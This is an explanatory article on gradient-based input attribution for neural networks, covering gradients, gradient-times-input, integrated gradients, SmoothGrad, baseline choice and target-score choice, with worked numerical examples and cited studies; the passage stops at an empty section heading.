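# Input attribution by gradients: what gradient-times-input and integrated gradients measure, and where they mislead

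## What an input attribution is meant to tell us

Input attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. Given the network and one particular input, an attribution method assigns each input dimension (such as a pixel, a token or a sensor reading) a number meant to show how much it mattered to the output. Three widely used methods compute these numbers from derivatives: the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, and integrated gradients (IG). They are quick to compute and work on almost any network, but their results are harder to interpret because "how much did this input matter?" can mean at least three different things.

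### Logits, target scores and gradients

For attribution, a trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns another list with one number for each available answer. The image classifier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so it receives 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) returns 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object it can name. These raw scores are called logits. A language model has a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a game-playing agent has one for every action. A final step, softmax, turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

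An attribution explains one number at a time, the target score. This is usually the logit of the class, token or action that the network chose, and sometimes the difference between two logits. If the target is a probability instead, an input's attribution can shrink just because another input is on. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two inputs whose sum passes through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When only one input is on, at a value of 100, it raises the output from 0.5 to almost exactly 1 and gets an attribution of 0.5. When the other input is on as well, the output is still almost exactly 1, so each input gets only 0.25, although each adds as much to the sum as before. If the target is the sum before the sigmoid, each gets 100 whether or not the other is on.

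Simonyan and colleagues had a related reason for preferring raw scores (logits) when they generated synthetic images to match a class. A class can gain probability just because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the image to depend only on the chosen class. However, an input that raises every logit by the same amount gets a large attribution for any single logit, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average weight across classes. Using the difference between two logits as the target score also cancels the shared part.

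The gradient gives, for each input dimension, the rate at which the target score changes when that dimension changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If a logit rises from 7.00 to 7.02 when one pixel brightens by 0.01, the gradient at that pixel is about 2. Arranging the attributions of all dimensions in the shape of the input produces an attribution map, which is usually drawn as a heatmap. Many older papers call it a saliency map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses red for inputs that raise the target score and blue for inputs that lower it.

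### Three questions in one word

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, points out that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. This can confuse newcomers, because the words mean different things in ordinary speech and the differences matter here. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition. It adds that the task is underdetermined because there is one prediction to explain and as many unknowns as there are inputs, so infinitely many sets of numbers would fit. A natural way to start narrowing the choice is to ask what the person looking at the map wants to know.

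An input attribution may be meant to tell us how the output would change if an input changed slightly. This is sensitivity, which the gradient measures by definition. It can differ greatly from what people expect. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a classifier correctly labels a photograph "rooster", although yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A sensitivity map highlights flower pixels, because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the score. The map correctly shows what to change, but a reader who takes it as a list of evidence would wrongly conclude that the flowers are evidence of a rooster.

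An input's contribution is how much of the output is due to that input, compared with its absence. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) contrasts contribution with sensitivity, using a picture of a scooter. Sensitivity picks out the pixels that would make the image more or less scooter-like if changed, while a contribution method divides up the evidence for a scooter that is already in the image. Measuring contribution always requires a baseline, an input that represents absence, such as an all-black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defends this comparison on the grounds that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

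The counterfactual effect is what would happen to the model's output if the input were changed to a specific new value. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution in language models, gives an example in which attribution marks "France" as the important word in "The capital of France is". We can check this by replacing "France" with "Italy" and seeing whether the answer becomes "Rome", which requires a second run of the model but no calculus.

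Readers of attribution maps often want the counterfactual effect and assume that the map supplies it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against this assumption in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They define a causal effect as the change in the prediction under an outside intervention on a feature, and they hold that gradient methods yield such effects only under assumptions about how the data arise, which papers rarely state. A gradient is causal in a narrow sense, since it measures how a tiny change to one input affects the model's output. But the changes of interest are seldom tiny, and in the world inputs seldom change one at a time. If the snow behind a dog were removed, thousands of pixels would change together, including some on the dog, because the light would change too.

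Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution. These terms can be confusing, because *Robust Explainability* and many other works use "local" for any explanation of one decision and "global" for an explanation of the whole model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts Ancona and colleagues' distinction, notes that a local attribution has to be multiplied by the input before it estimates a change in output, and concludes that the two kinds should be compared separately. A benchmark that ranks a plain gradient against IG on a single scale is partly comparing methods that measure different things.

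### The linear model, where nothing conflicts

All three questions have exact answers when the model is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds a weight for each input and b is a constant. Ancona and colleagues give the example of forecasting someone's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If we add 200 in cash as the constant, and the investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 80 into the second, the forecast is 1,050 + 800 + 200 = 2,050.

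| Question | Formula | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: what does one more unit add? | wᵢ | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution: how much of the forecast comes from it, compared with investing nothing? | wᵢxᵢ | 1,050 | 800 |
| Counterfactual effect: what if the investor had put in half as much? | wᵢ × (change in xᵢ) | −525 | −400 |

The gradient of this linear model is w at every point, so gradient-times-input gives wᵢxᵢ. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled in each dimension. Here the average is also w, and with a baseline of zero the distance is xᵢ, so IG gives wᵢxᵢ too. The two contributions add up to 1,850, which is the forecast minus the constant 200 that does not depend on either investment.

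The second investment matters almost ten times as much by sensitivity (first row), but the first matters more by contribution (second row). These rankings don't conflict, because sensitivity is useful for deciding where to put the next unit of money, while contribution shows where the forecast comes from.

Researchers have interpreted the linear model in both ways. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear score and treat the magnitude of each weight as the importance of its pixel, which leads to the gradient map. Sundararajan and colleagues start from practitioners' habit of debugging linear models by inspecting the products of coefficients and feature values, which leads to gradient-times-input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* shows that sensitivity analysis on a linear classifier returns the square or the absolute value of each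 weight, regardless of the pixel's brightness. A black pixel and a white pixel with the same weight therefore get the same number.

In the linear case, different questions about an input's effect don't conflict, because the same coefficients answer all of them. The effect of any change is the weight times the size of the change, and the effects of several changes add. But a counterfactual also depends on facts about the world that the model doesn't contain. If the investor has a fixed sum to spend, then taking 100 out of the first investment means putting 100 into the second, and the forecast rises by 895 instead of falling by 105. Both figures are exact, but we have to know the investor's situation to decide which change is realistic.

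### What nonlinearity does

Neural networks are not linear, and the three answers differ once the weights are no longer constant. Sarpong and Commey use the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for each input, so raising either one by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so each has a removal effect of 1. Removing both also reduces the output by only 1, so the separate effects sum to twice the joint effect. Gradient-times-input also gives 1 to each input, for a total of 2. IG from a zero baseline gives each input one half, which adds up to the output but doesn't match the effect of removing either input. All of these numbers are correct. They coincide in a linear model, but there is no reason to expect them to coincide here.

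The same thing happens in real image networks. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares over a photograph and recorded how much the classifier's score changed at each position, which measures the effect of removal about as directly as possible. The resulting map depended strongly on the size of the square, and it centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. So in a nonlinear model, even the effect of removing a given part of the input has no single value, because it depends on how much is removed at once.

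Gradients also differ from what people expect. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* describes an image of a camera in which many of the pixels with the highest gradients lay outside the camera. When the experimenters blacked out areas to the left of the camera and above it, most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside it. The paper concludes that gradients do not reflect feature importance. It seems safer to conclude only that they do not reflect contribution, which is what "importance" meant in that test. The opposite failure also occurs, because saturation can leave an input that matters a great deal with a gradient near zero.

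### Origins and uses

Gradient maps for classifiers go back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010), which defined the explanation of a decision as the gradient of the class probability at that data point. The gradient's sign shows which way the prediction moves as a feature grows, and its size shows how strongly. On the classic iris dataset, the explanations for two species pointed in opposite directions, because one has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor* and the other has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks, using the raw class score instead of the probability.

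Gradient-times-input followed in 2016. Shrikumar and colleagues observed that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps substantially, and that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The multiplication turns a measure of sensitivity into an estimate of contribution. The following year, Sundararajan and colleagues started from a list of properties they thought any attribution should have and published integrated gradients.

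People use these methods mostly for debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although their neighbours differed. This made them suspect a problem, which they confirmed by inspecting the architecture. It did not fully mix information between atoms and atom pairs, so the network could not distinguish those atoms.

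A second use is finding spurious cues, features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it. The standard example, which Wang and colleagues retell, is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the name "charles" counted as evidence of a yes/no question. One can check such a finding counterfactually by putting another name in the same question and running the model again.

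Researchers also apply attribution to agents that act over time. An agent playing a video game receives a new frame at every step and computes a logit for each action. Each frame can therefore have its own map, with the chosen action's logit as the target score. Someone who wants to know why the agent keeps turning left at a certain door has hundreds of maps to read and needs a way to combine them. Unlike with a photograph, they can also move the door and watch what the agent does.

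## How the gradient and gradient-times-input are computed

Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The forward pass computes the logits from the input. The user then chooses a target score, and the backward pass computes its derivative with respect to each input dimension. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding input value gives gradient-times-input. Both can be computed by hand for a small function, where their failures are also easy to see.

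### Forward and backward

Most networks in this literature alternate linear and nonlinear steps. A linear step takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, called the bias, to each. A nonlinear step then applies a fixed function to each result, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = 4·min(x₁, 1) + x₂, which rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and then ignores it. A network with a single ReLU can compute this function, because min(x₁, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁). At the input (2, 1) the forward pass runs as follows:

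1. The hidden unit's sum is z = 1 − x₁ = −1.
2. The ReLU turns this into h = 0.
3. The score is 4 − 4h + x₂ = 5.

The backward pass takes the same steps in reverse. The score changes by −4 per unit of h, h changes by 0 per unit of z (the ReLU is flat at z = −1), and z changes by −1 per unit of x₁. The chain rule multiplies these rates, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is (−4) × 0 × (−1) = 0. The input x₂ feeds straight into the score with a weight of 1, so its derivative is 1 and the gradient is (0, 1).

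In a larger network, many routes lead from an input to the score. Ancona and colleagues write the derivative as a sum over these routes, where each contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. A ReLU has slope 1 when its sum is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an inactive unit blocks every route through it. Software works backward one layer at a time and keeps one derivative per unit, so it doesn't have to list the routes. A single backward pass yields the derivatives for every number in a photograph, whereas nudging the numbers separately would take one forward pass per number.

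Two older techniques change how derivatives pass back through a ReLU. As Wang and colleagues describe them, the deconvolutional network drops negative derivatives, and guided backpropagation also drops those that an inactive unit would block. The results are no longer derivatives of the target score, and they cannot show that an input lowered it.

### Saturation

Gradient-times-input at (2, 1) is (2 × 0, 1 × 1) = (0, 1). The first input, x₁, supplied 4 of the 5 points, but its attribution is 0. This is called saturation. x₁ has already had its full effect, so the function is flat in x₁ where the gradient is computed.

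The zero gradient correctly measures the score's sensitivity to x₁, since raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 leaves the score at 5. But it badly understates x₁'s contribution, because setting x₁ to 0 would cut the score to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product is still zero. At (0.5, 1), below the cap, the gradient is (4, 1) and the products are 2 and 1, which add up to the score of 3. Integrated gradients avoids the zero attribution above the cap because its average includes the slope below the cap.

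In a flat region, the gradient can also miss the effect of a larger change to the input. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, raise this problem for language models and illustrate it with log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU. At z = −10 its slope is only about 0.00005, but increasing z to 2 would raise the output from nearly 0 to about 2.1.

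### What multiplying by the input does

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes how the map looks as well as what it measures. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues note in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the multiplication tends to make maps simpler and sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A hard black-and-white edge in the image appears in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

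Multiplying by the input also gives zero attribution to every input whose value is zero. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. If they run from −1 to 1, mid-grey pixels get zero attribution instead. Neither encoding is more correct than the other. Gradient-times-input compares the input with zero, so interpreting the map requires checking what zero represents.

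### Pooling over colour channels and embeddings

A heatmap shows one number per pixel, but the computation yields three, for red, green and blue, which have to be combined. In a language model, a token can't change by a small amount, so the backward pass stops at the token's embedding, the list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it inside the model. The computation yields one value for each of those numbers, and these also have to be combined into a single number per token.

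Suppose the products for a pixel's three channels are 3, −2 and −1. Their sum is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 6, and their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 3.7. Summing preserves the total over the image, so if the attributions added up to the score before the channels were combined, they still do. But the positive and negative products cancel, so this pixel looks the same as one the network doesn't use. The absolute sum and the norm both show that the pixel has nonzero products, but they lose the signs, and their totals over the image need not add up to the score. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value among the three channels, here 3, which also discards the other two channels.

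The best pooling rule depends on the quantity being pooled. Summing gradient-times-input over an embedding gives a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the whole embedding became zero. Summing the plain gradient gives the score's rate of change when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and there is no reason to care about that direction. A norm makes more sense for the plain gradient, since its Euclidean norm is the fastest rate at which a small move of the embedding can change the score.

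Whether to keep the sign also depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues found signed gradients informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, while absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one belong to the same class but have gradients of opposite sign. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests attribution on models with a planted trigger, likewise found that gradient methods consistently depended on taking absolute values. Reporting only "we used the gradient" omits a choice that can change the result.

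### When the products add up to the score

For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient-times-input products summed to twice the score. The same happens at (2, 3), where the gradient is (3, 2) and the products are 6 and 6 for a score of 6. In the saturated example, the products summed to only 1 for a score of 5.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains both totals. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number t multiplies its output by tᵏ:

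f(tx) = tᵏ f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and then setting t = 1, gives

x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ·∂f/∂xₙ = k·f(x)

The left side is the sum of gradient-times-input. Doubling both inputs of x₁x₂ quadruples the output, so k is 2 and the products sum to twice the score. The saturated function is not homogeneous. Near (2, 1) it equals 4 + x₂, and the theorem applies only to the x₂ term, which has degree 1 and value 1. The 4 doesn't depend on either input there, so it adds nothing to the sum.

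A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree 1. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum in the first layer, and therefore every ReLU output. The same happens in each later layer, so the logit doubles too. Gradient-times-input is therefore complete for such networks, with zero as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists the method as complete only for linear models, which is too strict.

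Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved a more general result: for a function of degree k ≥ 1, IG from a zero baseline equals gradient-times-input divided by k. They then trained three standard image classifiers with and without biases. They measured how often the right label was among the top five guesses, and the average relative gap between gradient-times-input and IG.

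| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap to IG with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small gaps that remain come from the numerical approximation of IG. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points here, although Hesse and colleagues caution that other networks may need them. The large gaps matter more for anyone with an ordinary network, because they show that gradient-times-input approximates IG poorly when the network has biases.

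Completeness doesn't guarantee that the score is divided sensibly among the inputs. The function min(x₁, x₂) needs no biases, since it equals x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (2, 1) its score is 1 and gradient-times-input is (0, 1), which sums to the score. But setting either input to 0 would reduce the score to 0, and x₁ gets no credit. IG from zero gives the same (0, 1), as the theorem requires.

### Biases and normalisation

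In a ReLU network with biases, the part of the score that gradient-times-input misses comes entirely from the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) showed in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the score equals the sum of gradient-times-input plus the sum of each bias times the derivative of the score with respect to it. In the saturated example, the output bias of 4 has derivative 1 and the hidden unit's bias of 1 has derivative 0, so the biases account for 4 and the inputs for 1. These add up to the full score, but attributing 4 points to the biases is an odd explanation, because those points are there only when x₁ is large enough.

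Batch normalisation makes the missing part larger. It rescales each unit's values using averages stored during training, and these averages act as additional biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these additional biases are often much larger than the network's explicit ones.

Language models usually divide each vector by a measure of its own size instead, which breaks the sum in a different way. For example, f = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) has a score of 0.6 at (3, 4). Doubling both inputs doesn't change the score, so the degree is 0 and, by Euler's theorem, the products must sum to 0. They are 0.384 and −0.384. A real language model also has connections that bypass the normalisation, so its total is not exactly zero, but we have no reason to expect it to match the logit.

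### The same numbers under other names

Two other popular methods are closely related to gradient-times-input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. It repeats this layer by layer down to the input. The epsilon-LRP variant adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it divides the difference between the score at the input and the score at a baseline.

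Ancona and colleagues proved that each method amounts to a backward pass with a different number in place of the slope at each nonlinearity. If z is a unit's sum, g(z) its output and z̄ its sum at the baseline, then:

- gradient-times-input uses the slope g′(z);
- epsilon-LRP uses g(z)/z, when epsilon is negligible;
- DeepLIFT, under its standard "Rescale" rule, uses (g(z) − g(z̄))/(z − z̄).

For a ReLU, g(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the slope. So epsilon-LRP equals gradient-times-input in any ReLU network, with or without biases. DeepLIFT also equals gradient-times-input if the baseline is zero and the network has no biases, because then every z̄ is 0.

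When a network has biases, DeepLIFT can do better than gradient-times-input. In the saturated example, the hidden unit's sum is −1 at the input and 1 at the zero baseline, so DeepLIFT replaces the slope of 0 with (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The first input then gets a credit of (−4) × 0.5 × (−1) × 2 = 4, whereas gradient-times-input and epsilon-LRP both give it 0.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT loses completeness in networks that multiply units together, as the gates in some language models do. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function but get different attributions from LRP and DeepLIFT. Two such networks always have the same gradient, because the gradient depends only on the function.

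Because of these equivalences, if epsilon-LRP and gradient-times-input produce the same map for a ReLU network, their agreement is not independent evidence for that map.

### Which score to explain

Using a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits as the target score can give very different maps for the same decision. For example, if increasing an input raises every logit equally, the gradient of a single logit with respect to that input is positive, but the gradients of the softmax probability and the logit difference are zero.

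Suppose a model has two classes with logits A = 2x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ + 2x₂. At (2, 1) the logits are 5 and 4, and softmax gives class A a probability of 0.73. Now add 5x₂ to both logits. They become 10 and 9, and the probability is still 0.73, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. As a classifier, the new model is identical to the old one. Its attributions for x₁ and x₂ under gradient-times-input are not:

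| Target score | Original model | After adding 5x₂ to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 4, 1 | 4, 6 |
| Logit B | 2, 2 | 2, 7 |
| Logit A minus logit B | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Probability of A | 0.39, −0.20 | 0.39, −0.20 |

If we look only at logit A, x₂ has changed from a minor factor into the main one. The difference between the logits is the same as before, and in both cases it shows that x₂ is evidence against class A.

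Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the trick works with any function of the input. So anyone who can modify a model can give its single-logit gradients any pattern without changing its output probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier, using heatmaps computed at its last convolutional layer. After the alteration, the heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while those based on probabilities did not change.

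That was deliberate sabotage, so it doesn't show that logit gradients mislead in ordinary models. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the part shared by all the logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could in principle produce models with the same output probabilities and very different logit gradients.

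Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients in ordinary networks often trace recognisable objects because the logits also encode, as a by-product, how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained image classifiers with a penalty that strengthened or weakened this encoding. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how well accuracy held up. By this test, strengthening the encoding improved the maps and weakening it made them worse. The strengthened model's gradients also identified the ordinary model's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary model's own gradients did. These results suggest that a clean-looking logit map partly reflects what images of the class look like, and not only how the classifier decides.

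Using probabilities avoids the shared shift, but the map nearly vanishes when the model is most confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, and at p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001. The gradient of the log-probability, a common target for language models, shrinks similarly. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small random effects of training can then dominate the gradient that remains.

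On the planted-trigger benchmark, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that explaining logits located the trigger better than explaining probabilities, for both gradient and integration-based methods. So logits can be useful in practice despite the theoretical objection to them. The difference between two logits avoids both problems and seems the safest default, but it requires naming the alternative class. The map for "why a husky and not a wolf?" will differ from the map for "why a husky and not a teapot?"

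### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with high values scattered over pixels that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel while gradually adding a small amount of fixed random noise to an image. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially.

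Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the input, adds independent random noise to each, and averages the n gradient maps. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or IG. This evidence is only visual, as they acknowledge, and a map can look better without reflecting more accurately what the network does.

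Sarpong and Commey show that when SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, it computes the exact gradient of a different function, the model's average score over noisy versions of the input. It therefore measures sensitivity over a neighbourhood instead of at a point. Averaging absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

Averaging over noisy copies fixes small-scale jitter, but it fixes saturation only where the noise reaches past the flat region. In the saturated example at (2, 1), the derivative for x₁ is 4 only in copies where noise pushes x₁ below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.4, that happens in about 0.6% of copies, so the average derivative is 0.025. Raising the standard deviation to 1 gives 0.63, and multiplying by the input gives about 1.3, still far from 4. With that much noise, the average gives little information about this particular input.

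SmoothGrad also keeps the underlying method's other problems. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that if the underlying method is sensitive to shifts in how the input is encoded, SmoothGrad is too. The shared-logit problem also remains, because adding 5x₂ to every logit adds 5 to the derivative for x₂ in every noisy copy, and therefore to the average.

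## How integrated gradients is computed, and what the baseline and path decide

SmoothGrad averages gradients around the input, whereas integrated gradients averages them along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a target score F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of dimension i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The variable α measures progress along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of the score in dimension i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in dimension i from baseline to input.

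For the saturated function 4·min(x₁, 1) + x₂ at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, α). The slope in x₁ is 4 until x₁ reaches 1, halfway along, and 0 after that, so it averages 2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 4. The slope in x₂ is 1 throughout and the distance is 1, so x₂ gets 1. The two attributions sum to the score of 5, whereas gradient-times-input gave x₁ an attribution of 0.

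For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the slope in x₁ equals x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the straight path from (0, 0) and averages 1.5. Multiplying that average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The slope in x₂ equals x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so x₂ also gets 3. The attributions again add up to the score, 6, whereas gradient-times-input gives 6 to each input, for a total of 12.

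### Why the attributions add up

IG is complete because of the fundamental theorem of calculus, which states that integrating a function's derivative gives the function's total change. Let g(α) be the score at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Then g is a function of one variable, with g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, its derivative is

g′(α) = (x₁ − x′₁)·∂F/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)·∂F/∂xₙ

where each partial derivative is the slope at that point on the line. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right side term by term gives the IG attributions. Therefore

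IG₁ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

The corners in a ReLU network, where the gradient is undefined, don't affect the integral as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points, because single points have zero length.

Completeness lets users treat attributions as shares of a score. In one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs contributed −3%. These percentages make sense only if the score at the baseline is close to zero. If the score were 3 at the baseline and 5 at the input, integrated gradients would divide up only the difference of 2.

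### Replacing the integral with a sum

Software approximates the integral with a sum over m steps:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, construct the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each of these inputs and record the gradient.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply the average, dimension by dimension, by x − x′.

The m inputs don't depend on each other's results, so a computer can process many of them at once. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

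Ten steps are too few even for the saturated function. The slope in x₁ is 4 at the first four points and 0 at the other six. (At the fifth point x₁ is exactly 1, where the function has a corner and software conventionally sets the ReLU's slope to 0.) The average slope is therefore 1.6 instead of 2, and the attribution is 3.2 instead of 4. With 100 steps, the slope is 4 at 49 points and the attribution is 3.92.

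We can detect this error without knowing the true attributions, because completeness requires them to add up to the change in score between baseline and input. Here the score rises by 5, but with ten steps the attributions add up to 4.2, a completeness gap of 0.8. With 100 steps the gap is 0.08. The usual remedy for a large gap is to add steps. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee used 500 in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), and suggested judging the gap relative to the size of the output, since there is no fixed threshold for "large".

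The recipe can also overestimate attributions. For x₁x₂, ten steps give 3.3 to each input, which is too high because the slopes rise along the line and the recipe uses the slope at the end of each step. Using the slope at the middle of each step happens to give the exact answer for both functions.

A small gap doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate, because errors can cancel. For 4·min(x₁, 1) + 8x₂² at (2, 1), ten steps give attributions of 3.2 and 8.8. These add up to the score of 12, so the gap is zero, but the true attributions are 4 and 8. Errors are unlikely to cancel this exactly in a real network, but it is still worth doubling the number of steps to check whether the individual attributions change.

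### What the baseline decides

The completeness gap can't tell us whether the baseline was sensible, because the proof works for any baseline. For the saturated function at (2, 1), exact integration gives:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −4 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has a gap of zero. On the path from (1, 0), x₁ goes only from 1 to 2, where the function is flat, so its attribution falls from 4 to 0. The 0 is correct, but it measures a different quantity, which is how much the score gained when x₁ rose from 1 to 2.

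Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, which would rule out (1, 0) here. But baselines that meet this rule can still give very different attributions. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the baselines (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3) all score exactly zero. The first gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 3 and 3, the second 0 and 6, and the third 6 and 0.

They also point out that a zero score is easy to produce artificially. An imperceptible change to a picture of a microscope can give it an elephant score of zero, and an attribution that starts from this image would partly reflect the altered microscope. They therefore want the baseline to carry no signal, as a black image does. Random noise would qualify too, but they say black may give cleaner edges in the map.

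For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses an all-zero embedding as the baseline, which is not the embedding of any word. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the limit of unimportance. For the translation network, the baseline sets every token's embedding to zero except those of the start and end-of-sentence markers.

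### Blindness at the baseline value

IG gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there. Gradient-times-input has the same blind spot at zero. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero. Sturmfels and colleagues show that the IG map of a killer whale photograph, computed for the image classifier Inception V4, does not highlight the black parts of the whale. Changing the baseline to another single colour only moves the blind spot to that colour.

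Completeness makes this worse, because the credit that black pixels can't receive must go to other pixels. In the earlier example of a black ball on a white background, IG from a black baseline divides the whole rise in the score among the white pixels, so the map makes the classifier appear to rely on the background.

The same happens with data in a table. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The model predicts a high risk for a patient with a level of 0, which would be fatal. But integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros gives blood sugar an attribution of 0.

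One can defend this behaviour, as they acknowledge, on the grounds that a baseline stands for missing features, which should get no credit. But this defence only works if the baseline value means "missing". Zero on a blood-sugar scale is an extreme reading, and a black pixel may be part of a whale.

### Other baselines

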